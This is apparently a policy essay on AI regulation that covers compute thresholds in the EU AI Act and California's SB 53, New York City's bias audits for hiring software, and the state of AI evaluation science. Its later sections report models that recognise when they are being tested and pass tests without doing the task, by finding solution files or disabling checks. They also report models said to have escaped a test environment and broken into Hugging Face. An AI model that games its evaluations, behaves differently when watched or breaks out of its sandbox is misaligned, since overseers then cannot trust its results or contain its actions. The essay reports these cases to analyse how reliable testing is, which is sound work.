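An inspector could check the figure against the hardware. If each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, 10,000 chips need about 104 days for this run. A company that reported a tenth of the computation would have to explain how it used the chips for the other 94 days.

The total also depends on what is counted. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should include only those. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 100 billion at a time would need 9 × 10^24 FLOP for the same 15 trillion tokens, just under the European threshold. The EU also counts computation spent on fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and on generating artificial training data. California counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier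 Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

### What weakened the measure

Training has become more efficient. If the computation needed for a given level of performance halves each year, a company can match the 400-billion-parameter model two years later with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and the European presumption does not apply to the new model.

Distillation is another way to stay below the threshold. A developer trains a small "student" model on text written by a larger "teacher". Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model writes 5 trillion tokens for a student with 100 billion parameters. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the teacher uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and training the student takes another 3 × 10^24. The total of 7 × 10^24 is below the threshold. Including the teacher's own training would raise the total to 4.3 × 10^25, well above the threshold.

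Developers can also improve a model after the main training run by fine-tuning it, which typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original computation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Both laws count this computation, but it is so small that it rarely moves a model across a threshold, even when the fine-tuning changes what the model can do. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 (European Commission (2025)), a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties, as a rule of thumb, only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation.

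Computation used while answering fits a training threshold worst, because it adds nothing to the training total. If the example model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, it uses about 8 × 10^14 FLOP. If it writes a million tokens, it uses a thousand times as much and may solve much harder problems, but its legal classification stays the same. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing compute thresholds and finds that none imposes a duty based on this kind of computation.

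| What the company does | Computation that counts | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains the 400-billion-parameter model | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Matches it two years later with more efficient training | 9 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Distils a smaller model from it | 7 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Lets the original reason a thousand times longer | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, combined several of these methods. Its V3 model used about 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold. DeepSeek then trained V3 further in reasoning to produce R1. In January 2025 the company reported that R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tasks. Epoch AI thinks training o1 probably took more than 10^25 FLOP, although it had too little information to give a figure.

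Some of these loopholes may be smaller than they look. *The Closing Window* (2026), which discusses how governments might restrain advanced AI, notes that a model that is dangerous only when it uses a very large amount of computation to answer may need a cluster of chips big enough for authorities to monitor. Monitoring large clusters would not help with a model that became dangerous with a few thousand dollars' worth of computation.

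### How well computation predicts capability

Many companies do not disclose how much computation they use to train their models, so Epoch AI estimates it for some models from their scores on standard tests. To check the method, its researchers hid the known figure for a model and tried to recover it from the scores. Their estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. DeepSeek-V2 took 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP to train but scored like a model that had taken 4.6 × 10^24.

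Computation is therefore a fair guide to test scores, but too rough to separate models near a threshold. The typical error is a factor of 2.2, so a model trained with 7 × 10^24 FLOP might do as well as one trained with 1.5 × 10^25, though the presumption covers only the latter. Epoch AI also had to limit its comparison to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, and did not apply it to reasoning models such as o1. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) similarly concludes that rules tied only to the scale of training are likely to be incomplete. He cites that year's International AI Safety Report, which found large recent gains from training after the main run and from computation used while answering.

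Test scores are themselves an imperfect guide to danger. A model may do well at mathematics and know little about pathogens, or the reverse.

### How many models exceed each line

Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 and another 22 that might be. It gives estimates above 10^26 for only two, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and labels the Claude estimate speculative. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so the totals for December 2026 are certainly higher. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast how fast these totals will grow.

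| Date | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025, Epoch AI's list | 33 | 2 |
| Start of 2027, Epoch AI's projection | Not given | About 30 (10 to 80) |
| End of 2028, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | 165 (could reach 306) | 81 (could reach 148) |
| 2030, Epoch AI's projection | Not given | 235 (61 to 528) |

These forecasts date from early 2025, and Epoch AI's cover only notable, publicly known models. Growth seems to have continued. In April 2026 the journalist Luca Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the European threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, put the leading models at about 10^27 FLOPs in November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

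When Biden signed his order, no known model had been trained with 10^26 operations. Grok-3 was the first to reach that level in Epoch AI's records, in February 2025. In a July 2026 summary, Epoch AI estimated that the computation used to train the largest models was growing about fivefold each year. At that rate, models would reach a threshold set at ten times the training computation of the largest existing model in about 17 months.

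### The defence of a first filter

Heim and Koessler call training computation an imperfect proxy for danger and want regulators to use it only to decide which models to examine more closely. Evaluations would then show what safeguards a model needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise proposes using computation to pick out models for scrutiny and capability tests to help decide when a developer must add protections. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also says computation is most useful as an initial metric.

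This is a good answer to the complaint that the threshold catches harmless models. If a model crosses the threshold and proves harmless, its developer has lost some time and money. The answer is weaker for dangerous models that stay below the threshold, because a filter doesn't flag them for examination.

The EU has a partial remedy. The European Commission's *Article 51* makes the legal test whether a model has "high impact capabilities". Using more than 10^25 operations in training only creates a presumption that it does, and a developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having these capabilities, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It could have used this power for a model like R1, provided it noticed the model in time.

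California's SB 53 lacks this flexibility because it writes the measurement into its definition of a "frontier model". A model trained with 10^26 operations or fewer falls outside the definition, whatever it can do. The European text keeps the goal separate from the measurement, so the Commission can replace a poor measurement without reopening the question of what the law is for.

### Whether the number should rise or fall

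Critics agree that a fixed number becomes outdated, but disagree about which way it should move. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She worries that capable models can fall below the threshold, because the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Sacks fears that a threshold will cover small companies. In October 2026 he objected to a draft federal bill, written by Anthropic, that would use 10^25, and predicted that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

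Suppose the first model able to give significant help with a biological weapon takes 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. If efficiency doubles each year, another developer can produce the same ability two years later with 5 × 10^25. A legislature with a threshold of 10^26 would then have to lower it to cover every model with that ability, or raise it, perhaps above 10^27, to supervise only the most capable models of the day. More accurate measurements of computation would not help it choose between these goals.

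Both laws lean towards supervising the most capable models. California has told its Department of Technology to recommend definitions that apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", and Article 51 refers to thresholds that "reflect the state of the art". This keeps the number of regulated models manageable. If the EU's threshold stays where it is and the median forecast is right, the number of models above it will grow from 24 at the end of 2024 to 165 at the end of 2028. The same number of staff would then have about a seventh as much time for each model. But a model that can help with weapons remains dangerous after newer models surpass it, unless defences have improved.

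A threshold could also move automatically. If it were always set at a tenth of the largest training run, Epoch AI's median projection implies that only about 11 new notable models would exceed it in 2030. But a company planning a run would have to know how much computation its rivals had used, which they often keep secret.

### Who can change the number, and whether anyone has

| Law | Threshold | Who can change it | Position in early December 2026 |
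|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The Secretary of Commerce | Revoked in January 2025 with the numbers unchanged |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | The Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object | Apparently unchanged |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 | The legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | Unchanged, with the first advice due by 1 January 2027 |

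The Commission can amend the threshold and add benchmarks or other indicators to take account of better algorithms or hardware. In February 2026 an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which drew on an MLex story. By April, experts and EU governments had called for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The version of the Act in force on 27 July still set the threshold at 10^25. Legislators had just amended many other parts of the Act through the Digital Omnibus and could have changed the threshold then, but they did not.

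California's Department of Technology can only advise. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* lists what the department must consider, including thresholds in federal law and international standards. The department must also favour simple definitions that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify. Those are the main advantages of counting computation, so the department may well recommend changing the threshold before it recommends replacing computation as the measure.

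### Testing the claim of lock-in

The history of these two numbers gives the Technical-first view some support. Officials chose 10^26 as a temporary threshold, and Biden's order required the Secretary of Commerce to replace it with better technical conditions. Trump revoked the order before that happened, and California then put the number into permanent law. Negotiators agreed on the European figure in 2023, and it has reappeared in an American draft three years later. People writing a new law may copy an existing number because it is familiar and saves them from having to defend one of their own.

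A threshold can persist without being locked in, however, and in Europe switching looks easy. Developers have not built factories or trained thousands of specialists around the figure 10^25, and most of them would welcome a higher one. The Commission can change the figure without a new law. It has not done so probably because a change requires deciding which models the EU wants to supervise. Bertuzzi also mentions legal predictability, because companies that have planned around a threshold dislike surprises. Kolt and colleagues' criticism applies here too, as the Act does not specify how many models, or what evidence about their abilities, would make an update necessary.

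A training computation threshold would be harder to lower than to raise. Lowering it would impose duties on companies that had none, and they would have reason to lobby against the change. Raising it would remove duties, and the people who lose protection are unlikely to notice. A legislature that is unsure where to begin therefore has a reason to start with a low threshold and light duties.

The outcome also fits a weakness in Collingridge's advice to make decisions that people can correct, which is that people may not correct them. Officials could easily have changed the threshold and had years of warning that they would need to, but they left it the same. A duty to review it by a fixed date, like California's, at least forces somebody to consider whether to change it. The Commission must update the threshold only "when necessary", and it decides when that is.

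### Revenue and other additions

Legislators have been quicker to add new tests than to change the computation threshold. A California Assembly committee added a revenue test of $100 million a year to SB 53 to avoid burdening startups, and the final version raised it to $500 million. A company that meets both the computation and revenue tests is a "large frontier developer" with the full set of duties, while one that meets only the computation test has lighter duties.

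Revenue is easy to check, and a revenue test answers much of Sacks's objection because it lets a startup train a large model without taking on the full cost of compliance. But revenue is a worse guide to danger than computation. A company with $3 billion from investors and nothing yet to sell could train one of the world's most capable models and still count as small. A legislature can reasonably use revenue to decide who can afford the duties, but this does not make the threshold a better measure of danger.

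Other additions are meant to cover models that the computation threshold misses. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 included models distilled from frontier models if the computation for the distillation cost more than $5 million. When the Commission considers designating a model, it can look at the model's test results, its training data and how many people use it. The Act presumes that a model has a large effect on the European market if at least 10,000 registered businesses have access to it. That indicator would cover a small, efficient model that was popular, but not one that a few people were using privately to plan an attack.

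## New York City's bias audits for hiring software

Legislators used training computation to measure danger because they had no better measure, but a measure of discrimination in hiring already existed. US federal agencies compared how often employers selected applicants from different groups. New York City applied that comparison to hiring software in Local Law 144, which the City Council passed in November 2021 and which was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, six months later than the Council had planned, because the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection needed three versions of the detailed rules.

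### What employers must do

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that produces a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output and "substantially" helps an employer screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) narrows this to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. The law normally doesn't cover a company that gives the software's score and an interview equal weight.

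An employer covered by the law may use the software only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The auditor must not have helped to develop, sell or use the software, and must have no financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website, including the source of the data and the results for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. It must also give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice, but need not offer them an alternative to the software. Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

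### The impact ratio

The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the group selected most often

Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and the software shortlists 100 of the men and 60 of the women. The selection rate is 50 per cent for men and 40 per cent for women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50, or 0.8.

Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group. Local Law 144 does not adopt this rule of thumb, known as the "four-fifths rule", or set any other pass mark. In one of the department's examples, software scores applicants for "culture fit", and 75 per cent of Hispanic men but only 25 per cent of Asian women score above the median, a ratio of 0.33. An employer that published this result would have complied with the law and could keep using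 the software, although it might face a claim under other discrimination laws.

The ratio also doesn't measure accuracy. Software that picked applicants at random would score close to 1 in a large sample, however many good applicants it rejected. The audit doesn't cover age or disability either. In 2023 the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission settled its first case about algorithmic hiring bias. The software in that case automatically rejected older applicants, which a New York audit could have missed.

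When software scores candidates, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can mislead when an employer interviews only the few highest scorers. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the ratio of the two shares is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, women are a quarter as likely as men to be interviewed.

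Small groups cause a different problem, because one selection can change their ratio substantially. In another of the department's examples, the software selects seven of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79, and one more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The department therefore lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. This is statistically sensible, but it leaves some of the smallest minorities without a result.

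Missing data can matter more. If another 50 applicants in the first example had not stated their sex, the auditor would exclude them. If all 50 were women and the software had shortlisted ten of them, the true ratio would be 0.7. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected 116 audits published by early November 2024. Most showed no apparent violation of the four-fifths rule, but the missing applicants could often have changed that result.

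Auditors may also pool data from several employers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs, and software selects 60 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women for one job, and the reverse for the other. The ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher is 0.67 for each job, but 1 when the data are pooled. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study that found tools could pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role. Pooling is one way this could happen.

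### Definitions of fairness that conflict

Better data would solve some of these problems, but people would still have to choose what to measure. An impact ratio of 1 means the software selects the same share of every group. People might instead want the software to make mistakes equally often in each group, or a given score to mean the same thing whoever receives it. These aims conflict when the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of suitable applicants.

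Suppose 100 people apply from group X, 50 of them suitable, and 100 from group Y, 20 of them suitable, perhaps because fewer people in group Y had access to training. The software gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1. Kleinberg and colleagues (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions:

- Among applicants with a given score, the same share is suitable in each group, and the score equals that share. If the score is 0.7, for example, 70 per cent are suitable. This is called calibration.
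- Suitable applicants have the same average score in both groups. Call it *s*.
- Unsuitable applicants have the same average score in both groups. Call it *u*.

Calibration implies that the scores in each group add up to its number of suitable applicants. So for group X,

50*s* + 50*u* = 50, or *s* + *u* = 1,

and for group Y,

20*s* + 80*u* = 20, or *s* + 4*u* = 1.

Both equations hold only if *u* is 0 and *s* is 1, which means the software never makes a mistake. Imperfect software must therefore violate at least one of the conditions. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and the conflict would disappear.

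Alexandra Chouldechova published a similar result for yes-or-no decisions in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Three tools that shortlist applicants from the same two groups show the trade-off.

| | Tool 1 | Tool 2 | Tool 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants shortlisted | X: 40 of 50; Y: 16 of 20 | X: 40 of 50; Y: 16 of 20 | X: 36 of 50; Y: 18 of 20 |
| Unsuitable applicants shortlisted | X: 5 of 50; Y: 8 of 80 | X: 10 of 50; Y: 4 of 80 | X: 4 of 50; Y: 22 of 80 |
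| Share of the shortlist that is suitable | X: 89%; Y: 67% | X: 80%; Y: 80% | X: 90%; Y: 45% |
| Impact ratio for group Y | 0.53 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

Tool 1 has the same error rates in both groups, but its choices from group Y are less reliable. Tool 2 is equally reliable for both groups, but an unsuitable applicant from group X is four times as likely to pass as one from group Y. Tool 3 has a perfect impact ratio, but misses 28 per cent of the suitable applicants in group X and 10 per cent of those in group Y.

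Research can fill in every cell of this table, but it cannot determine which tool is fair. That depends on whether the law should protect a suitable applicant's chance of an interview, the employer's confidence in the shortlist, or the equal progress of groups that have had unequal opportunities. Greater accuracy would not settle the question. Even a tool that made no mistakes would shortlist 50 people from group X and 20 from group Y, an impact ratio of 0.40. People may object to that result because they think group Y's lack of training is itself unjust, or may accept it because they think employers should consider only present ability.

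### How many employers published audits

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested the law from an applicant's point of view. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each, and also looked at the employers' profiles on two job sites. The researchers checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask what the search had missed. They counted 18 employers with audit reports and 13 with notices telling applicants about the software. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

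These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have sent notices only after people applied. The sample came largely from employers that recruit at Cornell University, so it may not represent warehouses or restaurants. Most importantly, each employer decides whether the law covers its software. Two companies can use the same product but give it different weight, so that only one needs an audit, and outsiders cannot see that weight. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call it "null compliance" when nobody outside a company can tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

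Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer has a reason to withhold a bad ratio, because publishing it could help someone win a discrimination case worth more than the fines for breaking the law, which Wright and colleagues calculate at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year.

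Little had changed a year later, when Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. An industry report had found that more than 98 per cent of these companies used software to manage applications, though the law does not cover all of that software.

### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The department relied on complaints, but 75 per cent of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made about hiring software to the city's 311 helpline never reached the department.

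The department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also reported that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the software.

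The 17 problems were only potential violations. Still, both teams had the same documents, so neither a lack of legal powers nor unsolved research problems can explain the difference.

### What went wrong

A better metric would not have produced many more audits. Employers that considered themselves outside the law would still have published nothing, and the helpline would still have misdirected complaints. The law's narrow scope and weak enforcement therefore best explain the small number of audits.

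The Council had considered a broader law. A summary by the trade association CDIA describes an earlier version that would have banned the sale of unaudited tools, putting the main duty on vendors. Vendors know how their software works, but employers and the auditors they hire often cannot inspect how it works. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reports that the original proposal was meant to cover most automated hiring tools. Gerchick and colleagues cite research finding that industry lobbying shaped the final definition of the tools covered.

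The impact ratio is based on federal guidelines that employers had used for decades, so the city did not commit too early to an untested measure. The ratio is also set in the department's rule, not the Council's statute, and the department can replace it without new legislation. Lock-in is therefore unlikely to explain why so few audits have been published. The method for scored applicants was less settled, and the department revised it during the drafting. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules also leave auditors to decide how to gain access to an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025), written by staff of an auditing firm, reports further problems with the metrics, the data and the groups covered.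 These gaps make the published audits less useful, but they do not explain why there are so few.

The law does not state its purpose, and this caused problems later, after an employer had an audit. When the bill passed, O'Brien (2021), in *A new bill would limit employers’ use of A.I. hiring tools*, reported that it would ban tools unless an audit could show that they would not discriminate, but the text does not require an audit to show this. Informing applicants would have required a public register and notices that people could find and understand, while reducing discrimination would have required a pass mark, or at least a duty to investigate a low ratio. The law has none of these, so even full compliance might have changed little.

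However, if the Council had set only a vague goal, such as saying that hiring software "must not discriminate", the department would still have had to choose between the three tools in the table. This case supports the Goals-first view only if the goal is specific enough to decide between measures. Researchers had already done the technical work that supporters of the Technical-first view could reasonably ask for, because the papers showing that definitions of fairness conflict appeared at least four years before the Council voted.

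### Revision and imitation

A legal compilation from May 2026 reproduces the 2021 law with the 2023 rule, so neither seems to have changed by then. Enforcement may improve before the law or the rule does. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff, a new research and data analysis division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, with a record of aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

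In October 2026 the Council considered a package of new AI bills. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that several would require compliance with standards nobody had yet written, and said clear standards should come before enforcement. Businesses do need to know what a law requires, but Local Law 144 largely met that condition. The department published its formula and worked examples about three months before enforcement began, and few audits followed.

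There is little evidence that other legislatures have copied the impact ratio. Gerchick and colleagues mention several proposals for regular tests of whether hiring tools disadvantage particular groups, but the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes the AI laws enacted around the country as limited in number and reach. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* describes a different approach in recent amendments to New York's anti-discrimination law. An employer whose AI system has a discriminatory impact must show that the system is related to the job and necessary for the business, and that no less discriminatory practice would serve the same need. An employer using Tool 2 would have to justify the tool's impact ratio of 0.40 with evidence about the job, which a city bias audit doesn't have to include.

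## Standards for testing AI models

New York could publish a formula for its bias audits because federal agencies had used one for decades. Nobody had a comparable formula for testing what a general-purpose model can do. The United States decided that researchers should do more of the groundwork before standards bodies wrote any standards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops measurements and technical guidance for industry, set out this policy in *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024).

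President Biden's 2023 executive order called for *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards*, which Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts (2025) reissued with minor editorial changes in April 2025, after the order had ended. The plan covered voluntary standards, not law. The order also required developers of the largest models to report to the government immediately, so even the Biden administration took the Technical-first view only about standards.

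### NIST's three tiers

NIST reasoned that good standards come from research and practical experience. It warned that a standard written ahead of the science might be "unhelpful, counterproductive, or even technically incoherent". It therefore ranked topics by whether people agreed that a standard was needed, whether international participation would improve it, whether having it soon would make a difference, and whether there was sound scientific work to build on. NIST applied these criteria by judgement, without a scoring formula, and expected the ranking to change.

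| NIST's assessment in 2024 | Topics |
|---|---|
| Urgently needed and ready for standardisation | Terminology; testing methods and metrics; ways to show where digital content came from; risk management; security and privacy; sharing information about systems and data; handling of training data; plans for responding to incidents |
| Needed, but requiring more scientific work or maturity | Measuring the energy and other resources that models use; conformity assessment, which means checking that a standard has been met; shared datasets for testing |
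| Needed, but requiring significant foundational work | Explaining and interpreting what AI systems produce; arranging how people and AI systems work together; measuring the performance of AI hardware |

Some topics had to wait for others, because nobody can check conformity with a standard that does not exist, and people cannot choose shared test data until they agree on what to test. NIST also thought that standards for managing risk, such as ISO/IEC 42001, were especially important while good metrics were missing. A company can write down who is responsible for testing a model even if nobody knows which test is best.

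NIST suggested that people writing standards look for common ground on values in human rights agreements that their governments had already signed. It ranked topics but did not rank aims.

### Whether testing was ready

Testing is the surprising entry in the table, because NIST called it ready. NIST called a topic ready if at least one part of it had a strong scientific basis. For testing, it had in mind general methods, such as how to show that a test measures what it is supposed to, and tests for bias. It said that red-teaming, tests of how AI affects people in realistic settings, and ways of measuring whether safeguards work might need further study. A government would need those parts most if it wanted to know whether a frontier model was dangerous.

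Even the ready part was less finished than it looked. As evidence that a foundation existed, NIST cited its own report, AI 200-2, which was marked "to be published". The report with that number, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), came out as a first public draft in August 2026, two years after the plan, although NIST's researchers may well have had an earlier version.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, was more cautious. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) called the science "too nascent" for independent tests to certify that a system is safe. By then the institute had been testing models for nearly a year. In January 2024, Apollo Research's *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* had described evaluation as "much more an art than a science". Apollo tests AI models itself and was asking governments and laboratories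 to fund research on evaluation, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but it supported its case with published experiments.

These positions are closer than NIST's label suggests. NIST had put conformity assessment among the topics that were not ready, so it also did not think anyone could certify a model. The three organisations differed mainly over whether to begin writing standards for the better-understood parts. But a legislator who saw only the word "ready" beside "testing" could easily have concluded that a law could rely on such tests.

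Apollo compared evaluation to aviation. Early in the twentieth century, pioneers were mostly trying to get aeroplanes to fly reliably. Between about 1920 and 1950, the industry and governments agreed on basic norms, but statistics could support detailed safety rules only after about 1960. Apollo would call a field "ready for law" at that last stage. But that history includes the US Air Commerce Act of 1926, under which the government licensed pilots and inspected aircraft more than thirty years before the field was mature by Apollo's account. If evaluation follows the same course, comprehensive rules should wait until the field matures, but simpler ones can come earlier.

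### Results that change with the prompt

Apollo's strongest evidence was that small differences in how testers present a question can change the result. One study it cites found that changing only the format of the prompt could move a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Anthropic reported a change of about 5 points from details such as labelling the answers (1) instead of (A).

Suppose a standard requires extra safeguards for any model that correctly answers more than 60 per cent of a set of multiple-choice questions about pathogens. A model scores 58 per cent when the answers are labelled (A) to (D) and 62 per cent when they are labelled (1) to (4). The standard then requires safeguards only if the test uses numbers, so a developer who can choose the labels will use letters to avoid the requirement.

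Larger differences come from helping the model. Testers can let it reason step by step, give it a web browser or other software, train it further on similar tasks, or ask it the same question many times and take the most common answer. Evaluators call the search for conditions that bring out a model's abilities "elicitation". In late 2023 Google's Gemini Ultra beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on a well-known general knowledge test by using a new elicitation technique. When both used the older method of taking the most common of 32 answers, GPT-4 was ahead. Within days Microsoft published another technique that narrowly beat Gemini's record.

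UK AISI used all these methods in 2024 and still had "a long way to go" before it could claim to be near the limit of what a determined user could achieve. Limited computing budgets make this worse. FAR.AI's *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, a summary of a July meeting of nearly 200 researchers and officials, lists among the field's failings that evaluators test models with only a fraction of the computation they use in deployment.

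### Why a test cannot show that an ability is absent

One success is enough to show that a model can do something, but a model may fail only because the testers did not find the right prompt. UK AISI also found that models can do well in one area of hacking and badly in another, so a poor score in one is little evidence of how much help a model could give in the others.

An evaluation can also miss rare failures by chance. A model that usefully answers one dangerous request in a thousand, on average, will usually give no useful answers in the evaluation with 200 requests. If the true rate of useful answers is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent requests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that testers cannot reasonably rule out after seeing none.

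| Requests with no useful answer | Highest true rate that remains plausible |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Apollo wanted a mature science to support statements such as "less likely than 1 in 10,000". Supporting that statement would take about 30,000 requests without a failure, and specialists would have to write and grade them. The calculation also assumes that the test requests are a fair sample of what people will ask, but an attacker will keep rephrasing a request until one version works and then reuse it.

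Testers who try many prompts and report the best score on the same questions will overestimate the model, because some prompts will do well by luck. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) therefore advises evaluators to use 70 to 80 per cent of the questions for adjusting their methods and to keep the rest for the final score. With 200 requests, that leaves 40 to 60 for the final score. If the model gives no useful answers to 50 held-out requests, its true rate of useful answers could plausibly still be nearly 6 per cent.

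### Models that notice the test

In 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and pollute less during it. A language model may also recognise a test and behave differently, even if nobody intended this, because test questions often look different from ordinary requests. Apollo reported in March 2025 that Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model, could often detect when its alignment was being evaluated.

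Evaluators can search the model's written reasoning for remarks that it is probably being tested. But the International Network cautions that a model may recognise a test without writing this down, and it considers measuring such unspoken awareness an open research problem. A standard could require evaluators to report the remarks they find, but it could not yet specify how much to correct the score.

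Models have also scored well without doing the task, by looking up answers online, finding solution files left in the test environment and disabling the checks they were supposed to pass. In July 2026 NIST announced a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, beginning with models that handle images as well as text. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* notes that the launch followed reports that OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Keeping test questions secret stops models from memorising the answers, but a model could still attack the computers where the answers are stored.

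### From a score to a harm

Even if testers solved all these problems and knew for certain that a model answers 80 per cent of questions about pathogens correctly, they would still have to work out what this means for public safety. In a milder example from NIST, people draw conclusions about "mathematical reasoning" from a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) that measures accuracy on mathematics problems. The step from answering questions about pathogens to making a pathogen is longer, since it involves materials, equipment and practical skill.

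UK AISI's answer was risk modelling, in which analysts write out how an AI model's ability could lead to harm, step by step, and design tests for each step. A novice who wants to make a weapon might need to choose a method, obtain ingredients and work out why an experiment failed. If the AI model is good only at the first step, a high score on a written test may matter little. The institute wrote that it could not translate test results into assessments of risk without detailed risk modelling. Risk models often draw on secret information about attackers, so outsiders may be unable to check them.

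The most direct evidence comes from uplift studies, in which some people attempt a task with an AI model and others use existing tools, such as internet search. Researchers have to find a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one, recruit participants and wait for them to finish. UK AISI allowed several weeks for its most intensive testing and a few days for automated tests. It used the quick tests to decide when to run the slow ones, but did not know how reliably the quick tests predicted the slow ones' results.

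Even grading can be unreliable. In a joint exercise by the international network, UK AISI and its partners compared AI and human grades of whether AI agents had behaved safely. The grades differed in about 23 per cent of cases for one model and 28 per cent for another, and the AI graders were more lenient in most languages. If 23 per cent of grades were in dispute in a 200-request evaluation, 46 answers would be affected, too many to support a pass mark as precise as two.

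### ARC-AGI-3 and the speed of change

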